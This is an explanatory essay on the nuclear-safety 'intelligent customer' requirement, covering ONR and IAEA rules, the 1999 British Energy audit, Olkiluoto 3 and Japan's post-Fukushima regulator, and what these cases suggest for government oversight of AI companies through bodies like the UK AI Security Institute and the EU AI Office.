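# The intelligent customer requirement in nuclear safety and what it offers AI oversight

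## What an intelligent customer is and what nuclear rules require

An intelligent customer is an organisation that keeps enough expertise to specify, understand and judge work that it pays others to do. The term is used mainly in nuclear safety. In Britain, a company that wants to run a reactor has to show the national safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that it has this capability, and international nuclear bodies ask for much the same under slightly different names. Governments that oversee artificial intelligence also have to decide how far to rely on technical work that they did not do themselves, as do AI companies that pay outside firms to test their models or that hand work to AI agents.

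A company that runs a nuclear power station may want to modify the reactor's cooling system. To do so, it needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the modified plant will be safe enough. If the company has few people who can model a burst coolant pipe, it may hire an engineering firm to write the safety case. Somebody at the company then has to decide whether to rely on it.

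### Why responsibility stays with the licensee

British law determines who is responsible for that document. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, with narrow exceptions, nobody may install or operate a reactor in Great Britain without a site licence from the regulator. As ONR explains in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), the licence goes to one named corporate body, the licensee, for stated installations in a defined place. The licensee cannot transfer it. Another company that wants to take over the site must apply for a replacement licence and show that it is fit to hold one.

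ONR attaches conditions to every licence, most of which set goals and leave the licensee to work out how to meet them. Condition 12 requires suitably qualified and experienced people in any job that may affect safety, including the engineering firm's analysts as well as the power station's own staff. Condition 36 requires the licensee to have enough money and people to run the site safely. If a licensee falls short, ONR can direct it to shut down particular operations and, in extreme cases, revoke the licence.

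The Act also makes the licensee liable for injury or damage from a nuclear occurrence without proof of fault. If a miscalculation by the engineering firm causes a release of radioactive material, neighbours who suffer harm can claim against the licensee without showing that it did anything wrong, so blaming the firm would not help the licensee. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the guide that inspectors use on this subject, says that contractors share legal accountability for the safety of their operations on the site. This does not reduce the licensee's own accountability.

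### The tasks, one by one

ONR defines "intelligent customer" as a capability, though people in the industry also use the phrase for the organisation that has it. A licensee has the capability if it can see when it needs work done, specify the work, set the standards for it, supervise it, and review and accept the result.

Recognising the need for outside help is easy to overlook, because at that stage there is no contractor to manage. Someone at the power station has to realise that the change to the cooling system affects the existing safety case and that the station's own staff cannot do the analysis. Inspectors ask licensees to explain how they decide when to seek outside help.

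The licensee then has to specify which faults the firm should analyse, in which operating states and on which parts of the plant. If the specification is poor, even a competent and diligent firm can answer the wrong question. So inspectors also ask how the licensee arrived at the specification, how it weighed the technical quality of the bids and why it thought the winner suited to the job. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nuclear Regulator's Role in Assessing Licensee Oversight* (2011), a booklet by senior regulators from nine countries, has similar test questions. They include whether the licensee's staff can draft the technical specification and choose between tenders, and whether they bear in mind that the best tender may not be the cheapest.

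To set standards for a safety case, the licensee must know what counts as a sound method and which data and assumptions are right for the plant. In ONR's example of a safety case written by a contractor, the licensee must be competent to make sure that the contractor is qualified, follows an appropriate method and works from correct data.

The licensee supervises the firm while the work is under way. The Nuclear Energy Agency booklet recommends hold points, which are agreed stages at which the licensee formally inspects the work. A licensee that waits for the finished document may not discover a bad assumption until months of calculations depend on it.

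When reviewing the document, the licensee's staff need to understand the limits of the analysis and what those limits imply for the plant, and be able to challenge the firm. The people who hold the intelligent customer role formally accept the document, and the licensee is then expected to lead the presentation of the safety case to ONR, which is hard to do without understanding it. If an inspector asks why the analysts assumed that a valve would close, and only the contractor can answer, the licensee has probably not understood what it accepted. ONR does not ask that the licensee be able to do the detailed analysis itself, and regulators and companies have argued over how deep its knowledge must go.

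### The international wordings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards national regulators use as a benchmark, prefers the term "informed customer". The term appears in a footnote to the IAEA's requirements on *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), known in the industry as GSR Part 2. Under these requirements, an organisation must clearly understand the product or service it is buying. It must itself retain the competence to specify the scope and standard of what it buys, and then to assess whether what it receives meets the applicable safety requirements.

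This is shorter than ONR's list because it leaves out recognising the need for outside work and supervising that work. The IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), the draft guide on how to meet these requirements, adds both. Under the guide, an organisation that uses outside expertise should know enough to identify and specify what it needs, monitor the activity, and understand, evaluate and use the results. Staff should also be able to demonstrate to the regulator that the purchase meets safety requirements. With the guide included, the British and international versions are nearly the same.

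The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA), which works towards a common approach among its members, is the most explicit that the organisation itself must have the competence. Its reference levels, which ONR reproduces for inspectors, call for competent staff "in house" to specify, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work. They also call for enough in-house staff, at all times, to understand the documents on which the plant's licence is based.

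ONR's guide contains one more definition, whose origin is unclear. ONR credits the IAEA with describing an intelligent customer as an organisation or individual competent to specify what it wants from a supplier and then to judge "whether the supplied product or service meets the specified requirements". But ONR's reference for this sentence is a 2011 booklet from a different organisation, the Nuclear Energy Agency, and the booklet does not contain the sentence. It uses the terms "intelligent customer" and "smart buyer" and explains the idea through the test questions above. *The Intelligent Customer*, a paper by Jones from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, refers to an IAEA definition written for newly built reactors. ONR's sentence most likely comes from an IAEA text on new reactors, and the reference number is probably a mistake.

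The slip matters because the sentence ends differently from GSR Part 2. In the sentence, the customer checks the work against the *specified* requirements, whereas GSR Part 2 refers to the *applicable safety* requirements. Suppose the power station forgot to ask for an analysis of a pipe break during refuelling. The firm's safety case could meet the specification in full but lack a justification that the plant needs, and a customer that checked only against its own specification would accept it. GSR Part 2's wording is better for safety, and ONR's own definition also guards against this error because it begins with understanding what work the plant needs.

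### Neighbouring terms

Intelligent customer capability is part of what ONR calls core safety capability, which is the knowledge, experience and staff that a licensee must keep within its organisation to stay in control of safety. The staff include operators and managers as well as engineers. A licensee would need core safety capability even if it never hired a contractor.

Knowledge can count as "within its organisation" even when the people who hold it are not the licensee's employees, as long as the licensee controls that knowledge and can rely on keeping it. ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement, but it also accepts staff on secondment from a parent company, provided they cannot all go back and leave a gap. It accepts embedded contractors too, who work for another firm but are trained in the licensee's arrangements and supervised like its own employees.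 An embedded contractor may act as an intelligent customer.

The core safety capability also includes the design authority, the part of the licensee that knows the plant's design and is responsible for keeping it sound throughout the plant's life. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) covers this role at length. An outside company, the "responsible designer", often has the detailed knowledge of particular systems, and the design authority then acts as intelligent customer towards that company. The designer of a new reactor may at first know far more than the licensee. ONR still counts the designer as an external resource, however long the relationship lasts, and expects the licensee's own capability to grow as the project moves from design to operation.

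In the cooling-system example, the safety case would ordinarily belong to the operations staff. The design authority would judge how the modification affects the design. The people in the intelligent customer role would manage the engineering firm and accept its work, and would probably include some from the design authority.

"Intelligent client" is a commercial term. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers and others use it for an organisation that runs large projects well, which includes testing the business case, securing the funding and getting value from suppliers. ONR says that the term overlaps with "intelligent customer" but is not equivalent to it. A company could control costs and deadlines very well and still be unable to tell whether a safety case is sound. Both roles can exist on one nuclear site. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body, describes itself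 in guidance for its staff as the intelligent client, while the site licence company remains the competent and regulated organisation.

### What inspectors look for

ONR's 2024 guide sets out seven principles for licensees that use contractors. In brief, a licensee should:

1. Maintain a core safety capability.
2. Stay accountable for the nuclear safety of all its business, contractors' work included, and keep control of it.
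3. Have a company policy on what to do in-house and what to buy, in which commercial reasons never override safety.
4. Maintain intelligent customer capability for all contracted work that may affect nuclear safety.
5. Give such work only to competent contractors with adequate resources and a sound management system, and apply the same test to subcontractors.
6. Make sure that contractors' staff understand what their work means for nuclear safety.
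7. Check that the work reaches the required level of safety and quality in practice.

Much of the evidence for these is organisational. Each licensee keeps a "nuclear baseline", a demonstration that it has the structure, posts and skills that safety requires, and inspectors expect it to show which posts carry intelligent customer duties. They look for a contingency plan wherever only one person holds such a role and, on construction projects, for a formal handover when the role passes to someone else. ONR calls the board the ultimate intelligent customer and expects it to have suitable training. Inspectors also look for unsafe or poor work by contractors and ask whether the licensee identified the problem. This may be the most telling evidence, since a company can have every post and policy in order and still miss a bad calculation.

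A licensee should supervise contractors in proportion to the risk. It may supervise a contractor less closely if the work matters less to nuclear safety, or if the contractor has a good record and sound quality arrangements. Work on the safety case for a reactor's cooling system would need some of the closest supervision. But the licensee must always have people who understand the safety case and the plant, however lightly it supervises a given contract.

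To explain its concern, ONR cites the construction of the Flamanville reactor in France and the Olkiluoto reactor in Finland, the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. It says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to such events, but does not explain how. These examples therefore show why regulators worry about contracting more than they show that intelligent customers prevent accidents.

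### The argument behind the requirement

ONR reads the intelligent customer requirement into the more general duties in the licence conditions. None of the conditions, as ONR summarises them for inspectors, contains the phrase "intelligent customer". Condition 26, for instance, concerns the control and supervision of operations, and in its inspection guide for that condition ONR looks for enough intelligent customer and design authority capability to define the work. The reasoning is roughly that a licensee cannot delegate its responsibility for safety, so it must be able to judge the work on which safety depends, and this takes knowledge held inside the organisation.

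Under British law, the operator cannot delegate its responsibility for safety, and the IAEA's first safety principle also places prime responsibility on the operator.

Because regulators want to prevent a release, a licensee's responsibility seems to require that it can judge safety for itself. Making licensees pay for any harm and leaving them to pick their advisers as they liked would not achieve this, since payment comes after the release and the Act limits the funds that a licensee must have ready for it. An insurer can pay for house fires without knowing how to wire a house, but a licensee decides from day to day whether to run the plant, alter it or shut it down, and it cannot decide well using a safety case that nobody there understands. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency takes the view that a licensee that cedes control of its core activities no longer holds primary responsibility in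 any real sense. Human Factors 101's *The "Intelligent Customer"*, an explainer for practitioners, adds that a company that loses the intelligent customer capability is losing its understanding of its own safety case, which calls its ability to operate safely into question.

The claim about inside knowledge is the most open to challenge, because a licensee can hire a second engineering firm to check the first, and licensees already do this. The Nuclear Energy Agency booklet endorses independent inspection agencies, which can make oversight more robust and bring specialised knowledge that the licensee lacks. ONR also allows licensees to use outside experts when accepting finished work.

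The booklet also points out that an inspection agency is itself a contractor. The licensee has to define the scope of the agency's checks as carefully as it defined the original work, and then oversee the agency as well. Another firm could check the agency, but someone would then have to judge that firm, so the chain has to end with someone who is not another supplier in need of checking. The regulator cannot fill that role, because regulators inspect only a sample of activities, and the booklet says their assessment should not duplicate the licensee's oversight.

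This reply shows only that the licensee must keep some judgement in-house. Choosing a reputable checker takes much less knowledge than checking a model of a burst pipe. If two firms work separately and reach the same answer, their agreement is evidence even for a customer who could not follow either calculation.

The second firm can't substitute for the licensee's own expertise when the two firms disagree, because the licensee then has to decide between them or know what further work would settle the matter. The firms may also agree because both relied on the same drawing, which shows a pump that the station replaced ten years ago, and somebody who knows the plant has to notice. The objection therefore shows that a licensee need not be able to redo its contractors' work, but the licensee must still know its own plant and understand what it is accepting. Many staffing levels fall between those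 two standards, and the argument does not determine which one a licensee needs. British inspectors had to take a position on that in 1999, when they audited the reactor operator British Energy.

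## Where the requirement came from and how much expertise is enough

The question arose because British reactor operators were cutting jobs. Most had been state-owned, with large technical staffs, until 1996, when the government privatised the newer power stations under a holding company, British Energy. By January 2000 British Energy had cut just over 1,000 jobs, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2000). Contractors took on some of the work, a shift the industry calls contractorisation.

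At first the Health and Safety Executive, which included ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), rejected the idea of a fixed limit on the cuts. In the *United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998), it said that the right level of staffing depended on which skills remained, what the site needed and how well the licensee controlled the expertise it bought, and that the licensee had to justify each reduction. It added that contractors had not so far caused major difficulties at nuclear power stations.

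It published this in August 1998. That summer its inspectors were at Dounreay, a former reactor research centre in the north of Scotland that the UK Atomic Energy Authority was responsible for dismantling. An accident in May had prompted an audit there, when a digger cut a power cable and part of the site lost power for 16 hours. After three months, inspectors from the Executive and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency made 143 recommendations, as The Irish Times reported in *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. They thought that the Authority depended too much on contractors and suspected that it had run plants without clearly knowing some of the risks. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* quotes their view that four years of reorganisation had "so weakened the management and technical base" that the Authority was badly placed to dismantle the site. The chief inspector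 nevertheless called Dounreay "currently safe". The reported findings do not connect the severed cable with the loss of expertise.

### The British Energy audit

British Energy ran its power stations through two licensees, one with six stations in England and the other with two in Scotland. Both began cutting jobs soon after privatisation. In 1997 and early 1998, NII inspected their procedures for managing the cuts and found them generally acceptable, provided the companies followed them rigorously.

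British Energy then proposed to merge the two licensees. Late in the discussions it disclosed that commercial obstacles might delay the merger for years, but it still wanted to combine the technical teams on 1 January 1999. By then NII had noticed weak safety reviews, late plant modifications and some poor technical advice, often enough to suspect a common cause. It allowed the two boards to combine but withheld agreement to combining the safety-related teams until it had carried out an audit.

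The full report is in the US nuclear regulator's files because an American campaign group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), submitted it to oppose the transfer of a reactor licence to a company that British Energy half owned. Between March and May 1999, NII's inspectors interviewed over 250 people in confidence, at the licensees' technical centres and main contractors, to find out what effects the job cuts had had. Earlier inspections had dealt with the procedures for cutting jobs.

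The English company had planned on "doing less, with less". Staff left, but the overall workload did not shrink, so the company brought in contractors, including some of the people it had just paid to leave. The remaining staff had to supervise the contractors on top of their own work. Some worked long hours of overtime, which the company's records understated.

The English company had not worked out the minimum set of skills it had to keep, so it was cutting jobs without knowing where to stop. In several specialist subjects it had only one expert left. Managers had noticed this for graphite, which forms the core of most British Energy reactors, and had begun to spread the knowledge to others. As a safeguard, nobody was supposed to leave until their manager had met certain conditions. But managers had weakened the conditions, so that "provide a trained replacement" might become "provide training",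 and they signed off some departures after the person had gone. The inspectors found only one manager who had anything in writing about the intelligent customer role.

The Scottish company had kept staff in their jobs until the amount of planned work fell, though it badly underestimated the unplanned work. It also had a register of specialist posts and the people qualified to fill them. For some subjects the register listed only contractors, and for at least one it listed nobody. NII concluded that in some areas the company could not base its safety decisions on its own staff's expertise.

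Some groups of staff, however, told the inspectors that the cuts had given them a better focus on both safety and commercial work. They said fewer technical groups now took part in each decision and maintenance shutdowns were better coordinated. The inspectors thought highly of the experienced staff they met and saw no sign that anyone was suppressing safety concerns. They judged the problems to be significant over the medium to long term but not a challenge to the immediate safety of the power stations.

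NII told both companies to stop the planned cuts until they could forecast their workload reliably and show that their way of managing change would not harm safety. It made 103 recommendations. Between the audit and the report's publication in January 2000, the regulator also added Condition 36 to nuclear site licences, which originally covered changes to a licensee's organisation or resources that might affect safety. The report mentions the condition only in a footnote and does not say whether the audit prompted it.

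The companies were slow to satisfy NII. When Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported on their progress, NII had closed 6 of the 103 recommendations and did not expect to close them all before late 2002. The hold on safety-related job cuts was still in place. By then the companies had a common register of skills, and senior managers had to approve any subject that few staff covered. A new procedure listed reasons not to use a contractor, such as the need to keep a skill in-house. Before signing a contract, the companies had to check that they had enough people to manage it.

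NII's interviews and records are good evidence of how the companies made the cuts and what expertise they had left, but much weaker evidence that the cuts had made the reactors less safe. NII did not compare British Energy with an operator that had kept its staff, and it had chosen to audit a company whose work already worried it. NII recommended that the Scottish company review incidents during the cuts to find out whether lost corporate memory had played a part, so it regarded the matter as open. Still, a licensee has to be able to show that it is in control whether or not an accident follows, and it cannot do so if it does not know which skills it needs.

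### Could you do the work yourself?

NII set out what it expected of an intelligent customer in an appendix to the audit report. It was using the term before ONR existed, although people sometimes credit ONR with coining it. NII did not claim to have invented the term, and chose it over two others in circulation, "informed customer" and "informed client".

The appendix sets a high standard. The licensee's team must understand what is in a safety case and also notice what is missing, which takes an independent idea of what ought to be there. It must spot where the safety case differs from the real plant. If the document assumes that a valve is normally open, somebody has to know that the operators now keep it shut. The team also has to know the limits of its own knowledge and how much those limits matter to the decision.

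NII believed that people keep this kind of judgement only by using it. It warned that key detail can be lost without "hands on" practice, and suggested that in-house experts should do research, help write technical standards and evaluate safety problems from first principles. A licensee therefore has to employ enough experts to do this work as well as supervise contractors, because their skills will decline if they only check other people's work.

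NII suggested a question for judging whether a team was good enough: "could you do the work yourself if the contractor was to disappear?" It then asked when the team had last done such work.

A licensee that always passed this test would use contractors only for extra labour, never for skills it lacked. In the same appendix, however, NII allows for an in-house team that cannot do a piece of work but can specify it, lead the contractor and accept the result. The test is therefore better understood as a quick check than as a rule, although it shows what NII wanted licensees to aim for.

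ONR's 2024 guide requires less expertise, since the licensee need not be able to carry out the analysis itself. The guide does not include an equivalent of NII's question about recent practice.

There are good reasons for the lower standard. A company building its first reactor could not reproduce the designer's calculations, so a strict version of the 1999 test would prevent it from ever starting. Some analyses are also needed so rarely that a specialist firm with many customers will get far more practice than any one licensee can. But a reviewer who has never modelled a burst pipe may not know which inputs people usually get wrong. NII's claim that skill fades without practice is plausible, though the appendix gives no evidence of how fast it fades or in which subjects.

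Reviewing can be practice if the reviewer does enough of the work. NII's inspectors praised the Scottish company's civil engineers for reviewing contractors' designs so rigorously that the review seemed to amount to a second verification. A licensee that did this regularly would keep much of what NII wanted without doing every analysis itself. A licensee that only read the contractor's summary and asked a few questions might still meet ONR's standard on paper. NII's question about when staff last did the work is therefore still worth asking, even if the licensee does not have to be able to do all of it.

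### Three hard cases

A licensee with only one expert on graphite would pass both of NII's questions if that person were active in the field, because it could do the work and had recently done some. It would fail them if the expert resigned. NII therefore could not rely on the test alone, and it told the English company to strengthen its staffing in subjects with a sole expert. The Scottish company aimed to have two qualified people for each specialist post, at least one of them an employee. NII treated this as a minimum and pointed out that it would still leave the company vulnerable.

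ONR's present guide allows sole experts if the licensee has assessed the risk and has a contingency plan, so the two standards differ little on this point. But a plan to advertise the post would help little in a subject with only a handful of experts in the country. The English company had found it hard to replace specialists who left, and NII warned it not to assume that it could always hire nuclear expertise. A contingency plan for a sole expert's departure also doesn't address the lack of a colleague who can catch their mistakes.

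The standards differ more over the Scottish company's "satellite offices", outside organisations that supplied technical staff under contract. The company could nominate the individuals it wanted, who met its qualification requirements and appeared on its register. If the contractor had disappeared, the company could not have done the work in subjects where it had no qualified staff of its own. NII accepted that the arrangement could help with the quality and consistency of the work, but decided the company relied on it too much in some areas.

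Under the 2024 guide, some of the same people might count as embedded contractors, whom ONR allows to act as intelligent customers. Being on the register would not be enough, and the licensee would have to justify the balance between employees and others. Allowing contractors in this role is reasonable as far as knowledge goes, because an engineer who has worked on the same reactor for ten years knows it equally well whichever company employs them.

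The engineer's employer can reassign them, go out of business or change hands, and it may also be the firm whose work the engineer has to accept. In 1998 the Health and Safety Executive said that a long relationship with a specialist nuclear contractor should not be a problem, provided that the licensee could judge the contractor's performance. But in some subjects, the only people on the Scottish company's register who were qualified to judge were themselves contractors. Embedded contractors can reasonably fill intelligent customer posts, but a licensee should not let them approve their own firm's work, and it needs an employee who could take over from them.

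The shared technical team that British Energy wanted raised a different problem. An expert employed by the Scottish licensee would sometimes advise a power station in England, and the English licensee would have to decide whether to act on the advice. NII thought this could breach the principle that each licensee controls its own operations and has its own intelligent customer capability. It asked British Energy to show how the licensee receiving the advice would review it. If that meant a second expert in every subject, much of the saving from a shared team would disappear. NII had earlier let the companies share civil and electrical engineers, and admitted only the scale of the new plan had made it look closely at the principle.

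ONR would now accept staff on secondment from a licensee's parent company, as long as the licensee had arrangements to keep the capability if any of them went back, individually or as a group. By 1999 the Scottish licensee owned the English one, so Scottish experts on secondment to England might qualify. English experts advising the Scottish stations would not be coming from a parent company and would need some other status. It is odd that the answer depends on ownership, since the experts would know just as much in either case. NII suggested that the simplest solution was to merge the two licensees, which would also have removed the objection without adding any expertise. The issue was control, including which station an expert would help first if both had a problem on the same night, and neither standard of technical depth can settle that.

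### Olkiluoto 3

Evidence from Finland suggests that even an experienced licensee can lose track of what its contractors are doing. The power company TVO already ran two reactors well when it ordered a third, Olkiluoto 3, from a consortium of Areva and Siemens. The consortium was to deliver a finished plant for a fixed price, but TVO held the licence and was responsible for nuclear safety.

In 2005 workers poured the concrete slab on which the reactor building stands. Several organisations had specified and tested the mixture. During the pour, somebody changed it to stop the pumps from clogging and the concrete from drying out. TVO and the Finnish regulator, STUK, learned of the change only months later, when test results for the finished concrete arrived, according to *STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases* (Routamo, 2023).

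STUK spent four months in 2006 investigating how safety requirements had passed down the chain of subcontractors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Areva had often chosen the lowest bidders, many of them without nuclear experience, and had not given them the close oversight they needed. STUK also thought the chain of command from TVO to the subcontractors was too long and that managers in the middle lacked the authority to step in when quality slipped.

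This supports the parts of the intelligent customer requirement on choosing and supervising contractors. It offers less evidence on how deep a licensee's technical knowledge must be. Even if TVO's staff had been able to design a concrete mix, that would not have helped while nobody told them the mix had changed.

More inspection did not fully solve the problem either. In *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks*, Oedewald and Reiman, two researchers who took part in the investigation, describe how the project hired more quality inspectors and simply found more deviations. Subcontractors received detailed requirements but little explanation of the reasons for them. Some foremen could not say how flaws in their work would affect the plant's safety, so they could not tell which improvisations were dangerous. Oedewald and Reiman conclude that the people doing the work need to understand its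 hazards. A licensee's staff must therefore also know why a requirement exists, well enough to explain it to a welder who has never worked on a reactor.

It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from poor oversight. Olkiluoto 3 began regular production in April 2023, some 14 years late and at about three times the first cost estimate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Final takeover of OL3 complete*. But it was the first reactor of its type, and construction began before the design was ready. Routamo adds that Europe had gone so long without building a reactor that it had lost experienced engineers and factories. Laaksonen (2011), then STUK's director general, pointed out that the supplier was also unused to a regulator that inspected detailed designs before manufacturing could start. STUK's findings support ONR's view that decisions about contractors contributed directly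 to the problems, but one investigation of one project cannot separate their effect from that of the other causes. Oedewald and Reiman do not think the problems can be attributed to any single organisation.

STUK had missed things too. Four of the five large forgings for the pressuriser, the vessel that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, had to be remade because a propeller in the factory's cooling pond had not been running. TVO, Areva and STUK had all surveyed the factory without noticing. Seija Suksi, who led the investigation, admitted that STUK had no systematic way to analyse such findings and trace their root causes.

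## Expertise inside the regulator, in nuclear safety and in AI

ONR's intelligent customer requirement applies to licensees, but nuclear regulators buy expertise too. A small country's regulator may review one new reactor in a decade, so it has little reason to employ a full-time specialist in every subject the review raises. Many regulators rely on a technical support organisation for scientific and engineering expertise. If the regulator's own staff cannot judge the advice, the support organisation ends up making decisions it has no authority to make.

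The IAEA's 2018 guide *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12) applies the term "intelligent customer" to the regulator itself. It does so in an appendix, which in IAEA guides has the same status as the main text. The IAEA had already used the term for regulators in GSG-4, the 2013 guide that GSG-12 replaced. The customer tasks in GSG-12 are close to those that ONR expects of licensees.

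### What a nuclear regulator must keep in-house

The IAEA recommends that a regulator keep adequate competence in each of its functions, including writing regulations, issuing licences, inspecting sites and enforcing the rules. This means its staff can write and manage a request for advice and act sensibly on the answer. The regulator may outsource complex or rare work permanently, but it should not delegate responsibility for any core function. For example, a support organisation could always model burst pipes for the regulator, but the regulator's staff would decide whether the plant was acceptable. The outside experts should be at least as well qualified as the officials who do similar work, so the IAEA accepts that they may know more than those officials.

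According to GSG-12, regulators in particular also have reason to keep expertise in-house, because their independence depends greatly on the competence of their staff. A regulator has to judge licensees' submissions as well as the advice it pays for, and a licensee usually wants a particular answer. Officials who cannot follow a safety case have to rely on someone else's judgment of it, and the people best able to explain it often work for the company that submitted it.

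Outside experts may also have ties to the industry, such as owning shares in a licensee, advising it on the same question or doing joint research with it. The IAEA wants regulators to eliminate actual conflicts of interest, and to discuss and manage potential or perceived ones. If an engineering firm works for both the regulator and a licensee, the regulator should check that separate units and people do the two jobs, and get another opinion if it cannot confirm this. A stricter rule might leave some countries with nobody to hire, because skilled nuclear experts are scarce, as the IAEA noted in GSG-4.

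Officials can also spoil the advice by pushing the experts towards a result, which the IAEA warns against. The IAEA wants a support organisation to be free enough to pursue an investigation until it can give a definite answer. When the experts deal with a licensee, an official should supervise so that nobody mistakes the experts' remarks for the regulator's orders. The regulator decides whether and how to use the advice and is fully responsible for that decision.

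It is less clear how closely the regulator should check its experts' work. In a comment on the draft of GSG-4, Japan suggested that regulators need not evaluate all outside work equally strictly, because experts' roles differ (IAEA, *Member States Comments on DS429*, 2011). The final text was similar. This approach is reasonable for a consultant who answers one narrow question, but it does not settle how far a regulator may trust a large, permanent support body like the one Japan had.

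### Japan before and after Fukushima

When the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator*, the government had created the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) in 2003 as a separate expert body to inspect nuclear installations and carry out safety analyses. JNES's several hundred specialists therefore worked outside NISA, the agency that made the regulatory decisions.

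A commission appointed by Japan's parliament to investigate the accident reported in July 2012 that NISA had lacked the expertise to regulate nuclear safety. The commission thought this had led to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. NISA had postponed new rules and let operators apply others voluntarily. The commission criticized NISA just as strongly for its lack of independence from the operators and from its own ministry.

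It is unclear how much of the failure came from a lack of knowledge. The commission also found that NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The regulator therefore had the most important fact about the hazard that destroyed the plant, but did not make TEPCO act on it. Stronger in-house experts might have insisted that TEPCO act, but they would still have worked for a ministry that wanted the reactors to run.

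The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a new and more independent regulator, replaced NISA in 2012. On 1 March 2014 it absorbed the support body JNES, with the stated aim of enhancing its overall expertise. The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014) put the new total at around 1,000, so nearly two in five of its staff had come from JNES. The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said that Japan had learned from the accident how much regulators need expertise.

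The merger did not solve the problem at once. According to an Associated Press story in Research & Development World, 17 experts who visited for the IAEA in 2016 found that the new regulator was independent and transparent but still had to strengthen its inspections and the competence of its staff. The law on inspections had hardly changed. Japan reformed the regulator's independence, staffing and safety rules within a few years, so the regulator's later record does not isolate the effect of bringing the experts in-house. But the case shows that a regulator can regulate badly even with many experts available to it.

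### Buying AI and overseeing it

Governments deal with AI companies in two ways. One is as an ordinary customer, such as a tax authority buying a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions. The authority can write a specification, compare bids, test the product and refuse to pay for a bad one, and all the customer tasks apply.

A government may oversee a company's newest model without buying anything from the company. It then has no say in the specification and no contract to enforce, so its influence comes from the law or from the company's goodwill. Its position resembles that of a nuclear regulator reading a licensee's safety case. If it pays an outside firm to test the model, it is a customer of that firm only.

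Overseeing AI requires expertise that buying it does not. A good procurement team can tell whether a chatbot gives correct tax advice without knowing whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. The two roles may also conflict, since a government whose hospitals depend on one company's models has a reason not to order those models withdrawn.

### Britain has the testers and the EU has the powers

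The UK AI Security Institute, founded by the government in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has plenty of expertise but no legal powers over AI companies. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to get past their safeguards, in some cases before release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and British law does not oblige them to hand over a model or wait for the results.

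The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, had about 125 staff in 2025. They included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts, and many had duties other than the safety of the most advanced models. The Office's legal position is much stronger than the British institute's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

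The Commission also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on chemical, biological and cyber risks. For those contracts it needs the same capability that a nuclear regulator needs when it hires a support organisation.

The British government placed its institute in a department that also promotes the AI industry, and the AI Office is itself responsible for encouraging AI in Europe. NISA was in a similar position. The IAEA advises that no part of government responsible for promoting nuclear technology should decide or approve a nuclear regulator's budget. Expertise will not protect either AI body if its parent organisation wants a particular answer, though these arrangements do not prove that either is too lenient.

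An expert body without powers may discover that a model is dangerous and then have to persuade the company not to release it. It may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about a company whose permission it needs for the next test. Officials with powers but little expertise can demand thousands of pages of documents without knowing which ones matter.

Even a compulsory test may achieve little if the testers are short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal to make companies submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough people and tools to keep up with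 every new frontier model.

A good technical team takes years to build, while a parliament can grant powers in one vote, which is an argument for hiring first, as Britain did. However, officials can learn some of what they need to know only inside the companies, and an institute that relies on invitations will learn mostly about what companies are willing to show it. The power to demand information therefore also helps officials build expertise.

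### The case for continuous supervision

Wills proposes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* to build up expertise and powers together by supervising AI companies much as governments supervise banks. Officials would have broad powers to gather information and discretion over how to respond. By law, a company would have to submit to supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would receive regular reports on its tests and safety measures, and could ask for more, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

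Supervision appeals in a young field because officials learn as they go. Nobody yet knows which detailed rules would make an advanced model safe, and Wills thinks rigid ones would soon be out of date. Supervisors could also find out about new capabilities before the public does and see how a company uses its AI internally.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the worst risks are likely to arise during development, for example when a company uses an unreleased model for its own AI research, so a test just before release would come too late to catch them. The essay recommends permanent teams that each follow one company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. By the essay's count, three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, so teams of that size would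 require 45 to 120 officials in total. That is roughly the size of the British institute's technical staff in 2025, although those people also do research and could not all become supervisors.

Under this model, officials would start by checking how the company manages risk and would look deeper when something seemed wrong. For example, they might try to reproduce a surprising safety result. A team that can do this nearly passes the old NII test of whether it could do the work itself.

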